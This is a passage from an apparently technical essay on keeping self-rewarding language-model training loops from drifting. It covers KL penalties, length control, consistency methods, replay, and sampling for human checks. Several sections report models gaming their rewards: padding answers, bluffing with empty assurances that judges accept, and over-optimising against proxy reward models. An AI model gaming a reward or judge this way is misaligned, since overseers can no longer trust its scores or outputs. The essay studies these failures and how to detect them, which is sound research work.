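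These formulas assume a numerical reward and exact updates. With DPO, if one answer in a pair always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities widens, so training has no fixed endpoint at any $\beta$. In practice, much of the limit on how far the model moves comes from the learning rate and the number of steps.

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) tests this directly by training two Llama models of about seven billion parameters on their own preferences, with and without an extra penalty. The paper calls the penalty KL regularisation, although its formula penalises the squared gap between the two answers' probability ratios. Over two rounds, Llama-2's average accuracy on five sets of questions with known answers fell from 49.4% to 40.1% without the penalty and to 48.1% with it. Llama-3, a stronger model, rose from 80.2% to 80.7% without it and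 to 81.8% with it. So the penalty prevented most of the damage to the weaker model, at least for two rounds. In He and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, a KL penalty only delayed the collapse of majority voting.

### Over-optimisation

The classic measurements of how far a policy can safely move come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people so they could measure the "true" score at any point in training. They then trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. When they trained a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, but the true score rose at first and then fell.

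Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that simple curves described the change in true score:

$$\text{best of } n:\;\; d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement learning:}\;\; d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Best of $n$ means sampling $n$ answers and keeping the one the proxy rates highest. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy, and larger proxies with more training data were more robust. On the best-of-$n$ curve, the true score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and returns to its starting value at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

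Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty during reinforcement learning. The penalty changed how far the policy moved, but at any given divergence the true score was about the same with or without it, so the penalty worked much like early stopping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for DPO and related methods, sometimes within the first pass through the data.

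These curves are useful mainly as a warning about the general shape to expect. The original experiments used a frozen judge, and the "true" score also came from a model. If the judge is updated during the loop, $a$ and $b$ can change every round, so a distance that was safe in the first round may be too far by the fifth.

### Length control

A developer can correct one bias directly if it is easy to measure, and length is the easiest. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* does this when it selects the preference pairs. Let $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest scores among the answers to a prompt, and let $\rho$ be a number between 0 and 1. The top tier contains every answer that scores at least

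$$(1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min}$$

and the shortest answer in it becomes the winner. The bottom tier contains every answer that scores at most $(1-\rho)S_{\min} + \rho S_{\max}$, and the longest one becomes the loser. Setting $\rho$ to 0 turns the rule off.

The four answers about the neighbour's gutters scored 3.67, 4.67, 3.33 and 2.33. With $\rho = 0.4$, the top tier starts at 3.73 and contains only B, the long guide with the false paragraph about the law. With $\rho = 0.45$, it starts at 3.62, so answer A, the friendly opening line and offer to share the cost, also qualifies and wins because it is shorter. The rule doesn't check legal accuracy. It avoided the error only because the longer answer contained it, and would have favoured the shorter answer even if the error had been there instead.

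The team tested several values of $\rho$ in the fourth and last round of ordinary self-reward. Answers averaged 1,967 characters before that round. With the rule off, they grew to 2,063, and the model won 36.1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, or 34.7% after adjustment for length. With $\rho = 0.3$, answers shrank to 1,806 characters, the raw win rate fell to 32.0% and the length-adjusted rate rose to 35.8%. A cruder filter with a 2,500-character limit lowered both win rates.

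The rule controls length well and changed the length-adjusted result by only about a point. The test covered a single round, starting from a model that had already been through three rounds of length control, so it probably understates the rule's effect over a whole run. The right setting depends on the judge. The team used 0.1 for ordinary self-reward but needed 0.4 to keep answers near 2,000 characters when the meta-judge was also in use. The paper gives only answer lengths for the other meta-judge settings, so it doesn't show how they affected quality.

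Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary loop, without any length control, for three rounds on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model already trained to follow instructions. Average answer length rose from 1,549 to 2,871, and the raw win rate rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 23.5% to 26.7% in the first round but then fell back to 24.0%, so most of the apparent improvement was padding. Their own method subtracts a penalty proportional to length from the judge's preference, but their weaker model's answers still doubled in length over three rounds.

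### Trusting judges that agree

Length control requires someone to identify the bias first. A more general approach is to discount any preference that looks unreliable, whatever the reason. Without human labels, the usual sign of reliability is agreement between two judges.

CREAM compares the current model with the one from the round before. The model writes five answers to each prompt. Both versions rank them by implicit reward, which is how much more probable an answer has become relative to the original model. Five answers make ten pairs. If the two versions order eight of the pairs the same way and reverse two, Kendall's $\tau$, a standard measure of agreement between rankings, is $(8-2)/10 = 0.6$. The method turns this into a consistency rate, $C = (\tau+1)/2 = 0.8$, which is just the share of pairs in the same order. Training then lowers

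$$C\cdot L(\text{best beats worst}) \;+\; (1-C)\cdot L(\text{worst beats best})$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss. With $C = 0.8$, this loss is lowest when the model's implied chance that the best answer beats the worst is 80%. Ordinary DPO would keep pushing that chance towards 100%, so CREAM supplies the endpoint that DPO lacks.

Wang, He and colleagues ran Llama-3 for five rounds, with these results for average accuracy on the five sets of questions:

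| Round | Ordinary self-reward | CREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% |

This is one of the longer runs in the self-reward literature. The ordinary loop ended almost 12 points below its starting point, while CREAM peaked in the third round and then slowly lost about a point. Five rounds are too few to tell whether its decline would have stopped.

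CREAM's gain doesn't seem to come simply from putting less weight on the DPO loss. With the ordinary DPO loss at a quarter of its usual weight, accuracy after two rounds was 81.3%, two points below CREAM's.

The questions cover school science, common sense, social situations and arithmetic. They all have answer keys, and most of the training prompts came from the same collections. GPT-4o also preferred CREAM's answers to the ordinary loop's in direct comparisons, but no people took part. These results are therefore weak evidence about human preferences.

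CREAM is meant to learn less from the pairs on which the two versions disagree, but the published algorithm averages $C$ over all prompts and applies that one number to every pair, so a doubtful pair counts as much as a clear one. If that average rate is below 0.5, the reversed pair gets more weight than the original. For the first comparison between successive models, the main results list a rate of 0.73, while an appendix gives an average of 0.39 and describes it as acceptable. If training used 0.39, the first round taught the model, on balance, to prefer the answers it had ranked lower, and accuracy rose anyway. I would want this discrepancy resolved before relying on the explanation of why CREAM works, though the results may well hold up.

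Zhou and colleagues look for agreement within a single model, between its written judge and its implicit one, which disagreed about half the time in the ordinary loop. Their method, self-consistent internal rewards, works as follows in each training step:

1. The model takes two of its own answers to a prompt, chosen at random.
2. The written judge compares them under two different instructions and in both orders, and the method averages the four results.
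3. If either judge is more than 70% confident, a penalty pulls the other judge's probability towards it and makes that judge more confident.
4. The pair goes into DPO only if both judges pick the same winner.

The model judges with its current weights, so the labels change during training as well as between rounds. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Starting model and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
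|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary self-reward | 10.7% | 12.6% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-7B, outside reward model | 10.2% | 12.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% |
| Mistral-7B, self-consistent rewards | 10.8% | 14.5% | 18.5% | 24.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, ordinary self-reward | 23.5% | 26.7% | 24.8% | 24.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, self-consistent rewards | 22.1% | 28.8% | 34.8% | 35.0% |

Consistency training accounts for only part of this gain. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round on Mistral-7B without the consistency penalty, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, compared with 24.9% for the full method. Some of the remaining gain may come from choosing pairs at random, which avoids the ordinary loop's bias towards answers its judge overrates.

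### When agreement is wrong

Agreement is real evidence when the judges make different mistakes. Suppose two judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. They agree on 58% of pairs, and when they agree they are right 84% of the time:

$$\frac{0.7^2}{0.7^2 + 0.3^2} = \frac{0.49}{0.58} \approx 0.84$$

Training only on pairs where two judges agree would be a clear improvement. Zhou and colleagues found that their two judges' shared verdicts were more accurate than either judge's verdicts alone on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known labels.

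Now suppose training makes the second judge copy the first. They agree on every pair and are right 70% of the time. Agreement has risen from 58% to 100%, but a shared verdict has become less trustworthy. Consistency works better as a filter than as a training target, because training on it removes the independence that made it informative. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, shared verdicts instead became more accurate over three rounds. But the penalty also makes the judges more confident, which is worrying in a loop that already tends towards overconfidence.

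CREAM reports that the consistency rate between successive models reached 0.92, while the accuracy of their rankings stayed at or below 70%. Each model is a slightly altered copy of the last, so consistency between rounds mostly measures how little the judge has changed. A model that never changed would be perfectly consistent even if many of its rankings were wrong.

Wang, He and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their loop converges. This version alternates between choosing the labels that best fit the model's current preferences and training the model on those labels. It converges because both steps lower the same loss. The resulting model and labels fit each other, but either may not fit what people want.

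Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) call the extreme case the "consensus trap" in *CoVerRL*. They trained a small Qwen model on mathematics by majority vote. During training, the share of rewards that matched what an answer key would have given fell from about 95% to about 80%, while the majority answer stayed correct on around 70% of problems. Reward accuracy fell because the wrong answers converged, so more of them matched a wrong majority and were rewarded. If all the model's answers to each problem agreed, reward accuracy would fall to the accuracy of the vote, about 70%.

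To remedy this, they have the model check its solutions as well as count them. It writes 32 solutions to a problem and then, as a verifier, reviews a sample of those that reached the most common answer. If at least half of the reviews are negative, they drop the problem from that step. The verifier also learns from the votes, because training rewards it for approving solutions that reach the most common answer and rejecting a solution that reaches the rarest one.

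Reward accuracy then stayed above 90%, and the accuracy of the majority labels rose from 75% to 88%, though some of that rise may come from dropping hard problems. Across three models, first-attempt accuracy was 2.7 to 3.8 points higher than with voting alone, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems and one of science questions. The verifier improved a great deal on mathematics, but on the science questions, which were not in the training data, the Llama model's verifier got slightly worse, from 56.9% to 55.2%.

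A verifier trained on majority votes can catch the votes' mistakes if most majorities are right and wrong solutions tend to contain recognisable errors, such as a dropped sign, so that what it learns on easy problems carries over to hard ones. Mathematics meets both conditions fairly well, but advice may not. If most of a model's answers include the false claim that the neighbour has to pay for the gutters, a verifier trained to approve the most common answer learns to approve that claim, because the answers contain no error as recognisable as a dropped sign.

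### Changing what goes into the pairs

Other methods keep the judge as it is and change the answers it compares. Temporal Self-Rewarding, for example, takes rejected answers from the original model and preferred answers from a temporary, further-trained one, so that the two kinds of answer don't become too similar. Wang and colleagues (not the CREAM team) prove that the DPO gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's internal representations of the two answers converge.

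The current model scores seven of its own answers and seven from the original model. The team pairs the current model's highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring of all 14, then runs DPO on these pairs to produce a temporary model, which writes seven more answers. If the current model scores one of these above the pair's preferred answer, the new answer replaces it. The team then discards the temporary model and trains the current one on the revised pairs. Because each round involves two training runs, the team compares two rounds of this method with four of the ordinary loop.

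| Llama-3.1-8B, length-adjusted win rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-reward | 8.7% | 13.3% | 17.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Losers from the original model only | 8.7% | 14.4% | 21.0% | 24.8% | 25.7% |
| Full method | 8.7% | 20.5% | 27.9% | – | – |

(An ablation in the same paper gives 24.1% instead of 20.5% for the first round of the full method.) Most of the benefit comes from the older rejected responses. GPT-4o graded both this benchmark and the examples that taught the model to judge, so the scores in every row may partly reflect a learned preference for what GPT-4o favours.

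Wang and colleagues call the first step "anchored rejection", but it doesn't anchor the loop in the sense used here. The current model still does all the scoring, the reference model is the latest one, and using the original model's answers as losers pushes the policy away from its starting point. The shrinking gradient in the ordinary loop also acts as a crude limit, since a model that can barely tell its answers apart stops changing much. Temporal Self-Rewarding removes that limit, which is what a developer wants if the judge is good, but if the judge overrates flattery, the policy will become flattering sooner. I would treat the method as a way to learn faster from a judge that has already passed some outside test.

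Replay mixes the original preference data back into each round. DICE, the method in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), starts from a model already trained with DPO. It ranks the model's new answers by implicit reward, corrects for length and adds pairs from the original dataset. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose by more than eight points.

Replay differs from the consistency methods because the old labels came from outside the loop and don't change with the model. How much they help depends on the mixture. Suppose answers that endorse a user's mistake win 30% of relevant comparisons in the seed data and 60% of those the model labels itself. With a share $s$ of replayed pairs, they win

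$$0.3\,s + 0.6\,(1-s)$$

of the comparisons overall, which drops below half only when more than a third of the pairs are replayed. A token amount of seed data would leave the bias in charge. Ferbach and colleagues' guarantee needed an even larger share of reference data when users chose among four outputs.

Replay also can't correct a habit that the seed data never covered. If no seed pair contains a confident paragraph about gutter law, the old labels do little to correct one. The seed labels may not come from people, either. DICE's experiments replayed pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled, so they tied the model to GPT-4's judgement and not directly to people's.

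### Near the starting model or near human intent

A developer could also skip the penalties and stop the process when the model has moved too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) propose this in *SAHOO* for systems that improve themselves over many cycles. They compare each new answer with the system's first answer and combine four kinds of change into a weighted index. The weights are 0.38 for change in meaning (measured by the distance between numerical representations of the two texts), 0.29 for shifts in the distribution of answers, 0.21 for changes in format and length, and 0.12 for changes in vocabulary. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks all of its explicit constraints, or if quality seems likely to fall back.

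The paper calls this recursive self-improvement but reports no update to the model's weights. After each cycle, the system puts its feedback into a new prompt, and the same eight-billion-parameter Qwen model tries again. The experiments therefore test how the system revises answers, and provide little evidence about the effects of repeated training.

Over up to 20 cycles on 189 tasks, quality scores rose by 18.3% on code, 16.8% on mathematics and 3.8% on questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. All 170 constraint violations occurred on the misconception questions, and more than half were fabrications. Average drift stayed below the threshold throughout, even on those questions. Sahoo and colleagues didn't run the same tasks without the safeguards, so we can't tell how much the safeguards contributed. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how many tasks settled within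 the limit, 27.5% and 91.5%.

A more basic problem is that the index counts any change as drift. Correcting "your neighbour has to pay" to "your neighbour doesn't have to pay" changes very few words, and so does introducing the error. Doubling the length would raise the index sharply even if the user needed the added text. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may miss misalignment already present in the starting behaviour.

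The same objection applies to every restraint that refers back to the starting model, and for the KL divergence it is possible to say how much protection closeness provides. Let $q_0$ and $q$ be the shares of answers that people would endorse on reflection, before and after training, and let $D$ be the average KL divergence between the two models. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, implies that

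$$|q - q_0| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

If $D$ is 0.02, the share can't have changed by more than ten percentage points. This guarantee requires no human labels, but it applies equally to gains and losses, and it weakens quickly as $D$ grows. At a divergence of 1.58, as in the example of the user's mistake, it allows a change of 89 points. Training that changes a model enough to be worthwhile will often push $D$ far beyond the range where the guarantee is useful.

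Staying close to the starting model also does not help if that model is already flawed. Before any preference training, some of the fine-tuned models that Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested abandoned correct answers under pressure more than half the time. A penalty that prevented such a model from changing at all would preserve its sycophancy. Conversely, a model can move far in KL divergence just by adopting a different but equally good phrasing.

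A reasonable first run would combine a frozen judge, the starting model as a fixed reference, length control and some replay of human labels. None of these requires the model being trained to judge its own outputs. I would log consistency between judges and use it to discard doubtful pairs, but I would be reluctant to train on it directly. The table compares what each restraint does and which failures it doesn't prevent.

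| Restraint | What it constrains | Main setting | Effect on drift | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, reference replaced each round | The size of each step | $\beta$ and the number of rounds | Delays it | Any steady bias in the judge |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | Distance from the starting model | $\beta$ relative to the range of scores | Limits it if $\beta$ is large, and limits improvement too | Faults in the starting model |
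| Length control | Padding | $\rho$ | Kept length steady for four rounds | Short answers that are wrong |
| CREAM | Confidence in the labels | Computed from agreement between rounds | Greatly slowed the decline over five rounds | Mistakes that successive models share |
| Self-consistent internal rewards | Disagreement between the model's two judges | A confidence threshold of 70% | Not measured directly; win rates rose for three rounds | Mistakes that both judges share |
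| Temporal Self-Rewarding | Similarity between winners and losers | Which model versions supply the answers | Sets no limit and may speed it up | Whatever the current judge overrates |
| Replay, as in DICE | Departure from the seed labels | The share of replayed pairs | Probably slows it; untested over many rounds | Habits absent from the seed data |
| CoVerRL | Popular answers that fail a check | The number of checks per problem | Kept rewards over 90% accurate in mathematics | Mistakes that the vote and the verifier share |
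| SAHOO | Change from the first answer | A drift threshold of 0.44 | Untested in training | Faults in the first answer |

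## Placing human checks: how many, when and on what

Each of these restraints misses some mistakes that only a person would notice, so a developer has to decide where to use a limited number of human labels. A spot-check can show when to stop training, as it did with Shafayat and colleagues' 174 held-out problems, or how often the judge is wrong. The developer can also use the labels in training, either to replace some of the judge's verdicts or to train the judge.

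Human labels change what the loop learns only if they are used in training. Measuring the judge's error every round doesn't correct it if the developer keeps training on the same verdicts.

### A few true answers in mathematics

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ran the cleanest test of how few labels can keep a self-training loop stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model wrote six solutions to each problem, then used its current weights to answer the question "Is the answer correct?" for each one. The reward was the log-probability of "Yes", and training favoured solutions that scored above the average of the six.

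Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model rewarded for giving the true answers. A frozen copy of the starting model worked about as well as the live judge. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. By then, the solutions were full of empty assurances that no other answer was logically possible, or repeated the final answer over and over.

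Adding judges didn't prevent this. The team averaged the verdicts of the model itself and three frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found wording that most of the judges accepted.

Putting the true answer into the judge's instructions for some of the problems did help. Accuracy stayed stable through the extended training when the judge had the answer for 10% of problems, and slipped only slightly when it had the answer for 1%.

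Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness. A simpler explanation is that they work like ticket inspections. The policy can't tell which problems come with an answer, so a bluff that usually pays off is occasionally very costly. If a bluff gains $g$ on unlabelled problems and loses $\ell$ on labelled ones, it stops paying when the labelled share $s$ satisfies

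$$s\,\ell > (1-s)\,g$$

Suppose the judge gives honest solutions a 95% chance of being correct, and a bluff raises that to 99%. On a labelled problem, where the bluff's answer is wrong, the judge's probability of "Yes" drops to 1%. If the reward is the log-probability, a bluff gains 0.04 on an unlabelled problem and loses 4.55 on a labelled one, so labelling about 0.9% of problems is enough to deter bluffing. If the reward were the plain probability, 4.1% of problems would need labels. These figures are invented, but they show why a small share could suffice. The labels must also be unpredictable, because if only algebra problems came with answers, the policy could go on bluffing in geometry.

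The result comes from one small model, on problems with checkable answers and nearly error-free labels. A request for a condolence letter has no single true answer to put in a judge's instructions. And if the people who supply the labels are also fooled by the bluff, the policy won't be penalized for it, whatever the share of human labels.

Even in mathematics, 1% is not always enough. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, trained three Qwen3 models by majority vote on the harder DAPO problems and supplied true answers for 20% of them. When they chose those problems at random, training still collapsed, and scores were about the same as with no labels. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of competition problems.

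| Model size | No true answers | 20%, chosen at random | 20%, chosen by their method | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.2% | 22.9% | 25.7% | 26.7% |
| 4 billion | 32.0% | 32.2% | 37.1% | 41.1% |
| 8 billion | 36.5% | 35.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |

Choosing the problems on which the model's answers were most scattered did little better than choosing at random. CARE, a method proposed in the same paper, uses two small classifiers. One estimates whether the majority answer to a problem is right, and CARE keeps the most reliable majority answers as labels. The other estimates how much the true answer would change the update on each remaining problem, and CARE requests true answers where the change would be largest.

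If five of eight answers agree on a wrong result and the other three are right, the true answer reverses every reward. If none of the eight is right, the true answer only cancels the rewards, because all eight then score the same. CARE drops the doubtful problems that it doesn't label. Dropping them matters because the simpler selection methods did better with training on the labelled problems alone than with the self-labelled ones added.

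The two results probably differ because the failures differ. In Rentschler and Roberts' runs, one trick worked on every problem, so catching it on any problem discouraged it on all of them. Majority voting on hard problems also teaches many separate mistakes, and a true answer to one problem doesn't correct the others. Preference training could well have both kinds of failure. A few random checks might deter a trick such as opening with a compliment, but false beliefs about gutter law and tenancy deposits are separate mistakes, and each needs its own label.

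### Relabelling and routing preferences

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1% experiment with human preferences. The closest study of relabelling is *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025). In each of four rounds, a small policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a seven-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people and chose the better answer in each pair. The team trained a much smaller reward model on those choices, then trained the policy against it.

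With labels from the first round only, the true score fell below zero once the policy moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Pooling the labels from every round worked better than using only the newest.

Restarting the policy from its original weights each round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from its latest weights never recovered from over-optimising in the early rounds, even though its reward model was still receiving new labels. Self-rewarding loops normally continue from the latest model, so they may have the same problem, which suggests checking early and keeping a checkpoint to return to. The labels were simulated, though, so they had none of the inconsistency or changing standards of real raters.

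Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, studied which preferences to send to people, using human labels from two existing datasets. GPT-4o first labelled every pair. The team trained a reward model on those labels and ranked the pairs by how strongly the model agreed with GPT-4o's label. They selected pairs for human labelling from the low end of the ranking, where GPT-4o was most likely to be wrong, then retrained the reward model and repeated the process.

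On a dataset of assistant conversations, this raised agreement with human labels from 74.7% to 89.6%, using human labels for 6% of the data. On TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries, it raised agreement from 78.8% to 88.0%, using human labels for 7% of the data.

 

Random selection helped much less, and with no human labels at all, five rounds of retraining added less than a point on either dataset.

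The human labels also needed extra weight. The full method repeats each one four times and leaves out doubtful machine labels. Without those two steps, five rounds raised agreement on the conversations only from 75.0% to 75.8%, while the full method reached 87.7%. A developer who adds a few hundred human labels to thousands of machine labels may therefore see almost no effect.

Routing of this kind can miss consistent errors. If GPT-4o consistently rates long answers higher, the reward model learns that as a strong pattern, and the affected pairs rank among the most trustworthy. Xu and colleagues guard against this by having people check a small sample of high-confidence pairs, under 0.1% of the data. A loop that trains on its own judgments for many rounds needs a larger random sample, because consistent errors are the ones it amplifies.

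### How many labels

Suppose a judge is known to agree with people on 80% of pairs, and a developer wants to notice if agreement falls to 75%. For a fall of size $\delta$ from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of labels needed is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% takes about 530 labels, while a fall to 70% takes about 140 and a fall to 78% takes about 3,200. If the developer also has to estimate the 80% from a sample, detecting the fall to 75% takes about 1,100 labels in each of the two rounds.

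Random checks can miss rare faults. If a fault is present in a share $f$ of outputs, the chance that $n$ random checks all miss it is $(1-f)^n$. For a fault in 1% of outputs, that chance is 37% with 100 checks and 5% with 300. If reviewers recognise the fault only half the time they see it, the chance of missing it in 300 checks rises to 22%.

Targeting checks helps a great deal when the developer has some clue to where the fault lies. Suppose 1% of outputs are faulty, and a search for newly common phrases flags 5% of all outputs, including 60% of the faulty ones. The fault rate among flagged outputs is then 12%, so 30 checks of them would miss the fault only 2% of the time. But a targeted sample can't show how common the fault is overall unless the developer corrects for how the items were chosen, so the random sample has to stay separate.

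Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. If agreement never changes, a developer who tests at the 5% level after each of 20 rounds has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

### Correcting a large judged sample

A judge can grade far more answers than people can, and a small human-labeled sample can be used to correct for the judge's average error. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. For example, if the judge accepts 60% of 20,000 current answers, people can label a random 400 of those answers, and the average difference between their labels and the judge's can be used to correct the 60% figure.

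| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge accepts** | 200 | 48 |
| **Judge rejects** | 16 | 136 |

In this sample the judge accepts 62% and people accept 54%, so the judge overstates acceptance by eight points. The corrected estimate is 60% minus eight points, or 52%. In general, with $J$ and $H$ equal to 1 when the judge or a person accepts an answer,

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}(H_k - J_k)$$

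The 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 points for the 400 human labels alone. Adding the judge's verdicts gives the same precision as about 630 human labels would alone.

The number of labels saved depends on how often the judge agrees with people, which for this judge is 84% of answers. At 80% agreement, with acceptance near half and no overall bias, 400 labels would give about the same precision as 500 labels without the judge. At 75%, the simple version of the method would save nothing. Agreement of about 80% is typical for human preferences, so the main benefit there is an unbiased estimate rather than a large saving in labels.

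Luo and Gao (2026), in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, describe a related correction from work at Meta. It uses the judge's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR). If the true rate is $p$, the judge should report

$$\text{FPR} + (\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,p$$

In the example, the judge accepts 93% of the answers that people accept and 26% of those that people reject. If the share of answers that people accept rose by ten percentage points, the share that the judge accepts would therefore rise by only 6.7 points.

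The correction works only while the error rates stay the same, and a self-rewarding loop tends to change them. Suppose training leads the policy to write bad answers that the judge accepts, raising the false-positive rate from 26% to 36%. The judged acceptance rate then rises from 60% to 65%, even though the answers are no better. Luo and Gao advise remeasuring the error rates after any change to the product, the judge's prompt or the underlying model, which in a self-rewarding loop means after every round.

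These corrections improve the developer's estimate but don't change the reward. To change what the model learns, the developer has to use the labels in training or adjust the scores. For example, if the labels show that the judge overrates answers with a paragraph of legal advice by one point, the developer could subtract a point from those answers before forming the preference pairs. That would remove the incentive to include such a paragraph.

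### Fixed items and fresh ones

When agreement between the judge and humans on current answers falls, the judge or the answers may have changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes with an anchor set that the current judge re-scores throughout monitoring. A consistent shift in the gap between judge and human scores on that set can only come from the judge.

To allow continuous checking without piling up false alarms, Li uses a test that works like a series of bets. It starts with one unit of money. Before each re-scoring, it stakes some of that money on the judge being harsher than at the start, using only past results to set the stake. After the result, the money is multiplied by

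$$1 + \lambda\,(q_0 - g)$$

where $\lambda$ is the stake, $q_0$ is the original average gap and $g$ is the new one. A matching bet covers a more lenient judge. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten such bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%, however often somebody looks.

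Li tried this on streams of 1,200 items in which the judge changed partway through. In one experiment, a newer Gemini model replaced the old one and gave scores up to 0.07 higher on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring for every five items, the test detected the change in all 60 runs on assistant answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A conventional test, repeated at every observation, raised false alarms on 75% of the assistant-answer streams in which nothing had changed.

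In a self-rewarding loop the judge changes every round by design, so the useful check is whether it has moved towards human judgements or away from them. Re-grading the whole anchor set each round measures this fairly precisely. Suppose a new judge reverses its verdict on 20 of 200 anchor pairs, from right to wrong on 14 and from wrong to right on six. Agreement has fallen by four points, with a standard error of 2.2. If each round used a separate sample of 200 pairs, the standard error of the change would be about four points, because the difficulty of the items would vary as well.

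A fixed anchor set can't show when a judge handles old answers well but new ones badly, so human checks also need fresh items. Comparing the results on the two sets narrows down the cause of a problem.

| Agreement on fixed items | Agreement on fresh items | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No drift large enough for the samples to detect |
| Falls | Falls | The judge has become less reliable |
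| Steady | Falls | The new answers are of a kind the judge handles badly, or are harder to tell apart |
| Falls | Steady | The judge has got worse at kinds of answer the policy now rarely writes |

Anchor labels also become outdated. Li notes that if the human standard changes, a gap between the judge and the old labels no longer means that the judge has drifted. Replacing a tenth of the anchor set each round keeps it current while leaving enough items in common to compare consecutive rounds.

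### When people are the weak instrument

All of this treats human labels as the standard, and there are good reasons to doubt them.

People who see a model's verdict before forming their own tend to accept it. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calls this rubber-stamping and cites experiments in which people agreed with a model even when it was wrong. Hiding the verdict prevents this, but raters must then judge a long answer with only a vague question to guide them.

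Dietz proposes that people set the criteria and the model check answers against them. An expert highlights what matters in some sample answers and marks each point as essential, desirable or something to avoid. The model turns these notes into consistent questions and uses them to check every answer. For the gutter request, an expert might list "says the neighbour must pay" as something to avoid. Dietz has built a prototype but reports no trial with users, and the method can only catch faults someone has thought to list.

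Human standards may also shift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate the same human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers' overall scores were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect consistency. Scores rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but this was not statistically significant, so the study is better evidence that raters are inconsistent than that their standards shift in one direction.

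The team also tuned a system to the first ratings and had it choose new AI-generated ideas, which scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones. This gain disappeared when the team subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea. The difference became −0.16, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45, which is too wide to rule out a modest real gain. Zhang and colleagues recommend including repeated items in every wave of ratings. That would work well in a self-rewarding loop, since raters who see the model's output every week may get used to its patterns. Asking for comparisons instead of scores should also help, because a rater who becomes more generous will view both answers more favorably.

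Raters can share the judge's biases, such as a preference for answers that endorse a user's mistake, and neither blind labelling nor a larger sample fixes that. A better remedy is to ask raters to check a specific fact instead of asking which answer they prefer. For example, raters who know that the neighbour doesn't have to pay can check whether the answer says so. Choosing different raters may help too, as the contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggested.

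A drop in a judge's accuracy is harder still to detect on expert work, where raters are right less often. If the judge's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and its errors are independent of the raters', its agreement with raters who are right 90% of the time falls from 82% to 74%. Detecting that change takes about 200 labels. With raters who are right 65% of the time, agreement falls only from 62% to 59%, and detecting the change takes about 2,100 labels.

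The obvious response is to give raters help, and some evidence supports this. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares several ways of labelling preferences against a set of trusted human labels.

| Who labelled | Agreement on objective items | Agreement on subjective items |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 81% | 76% |
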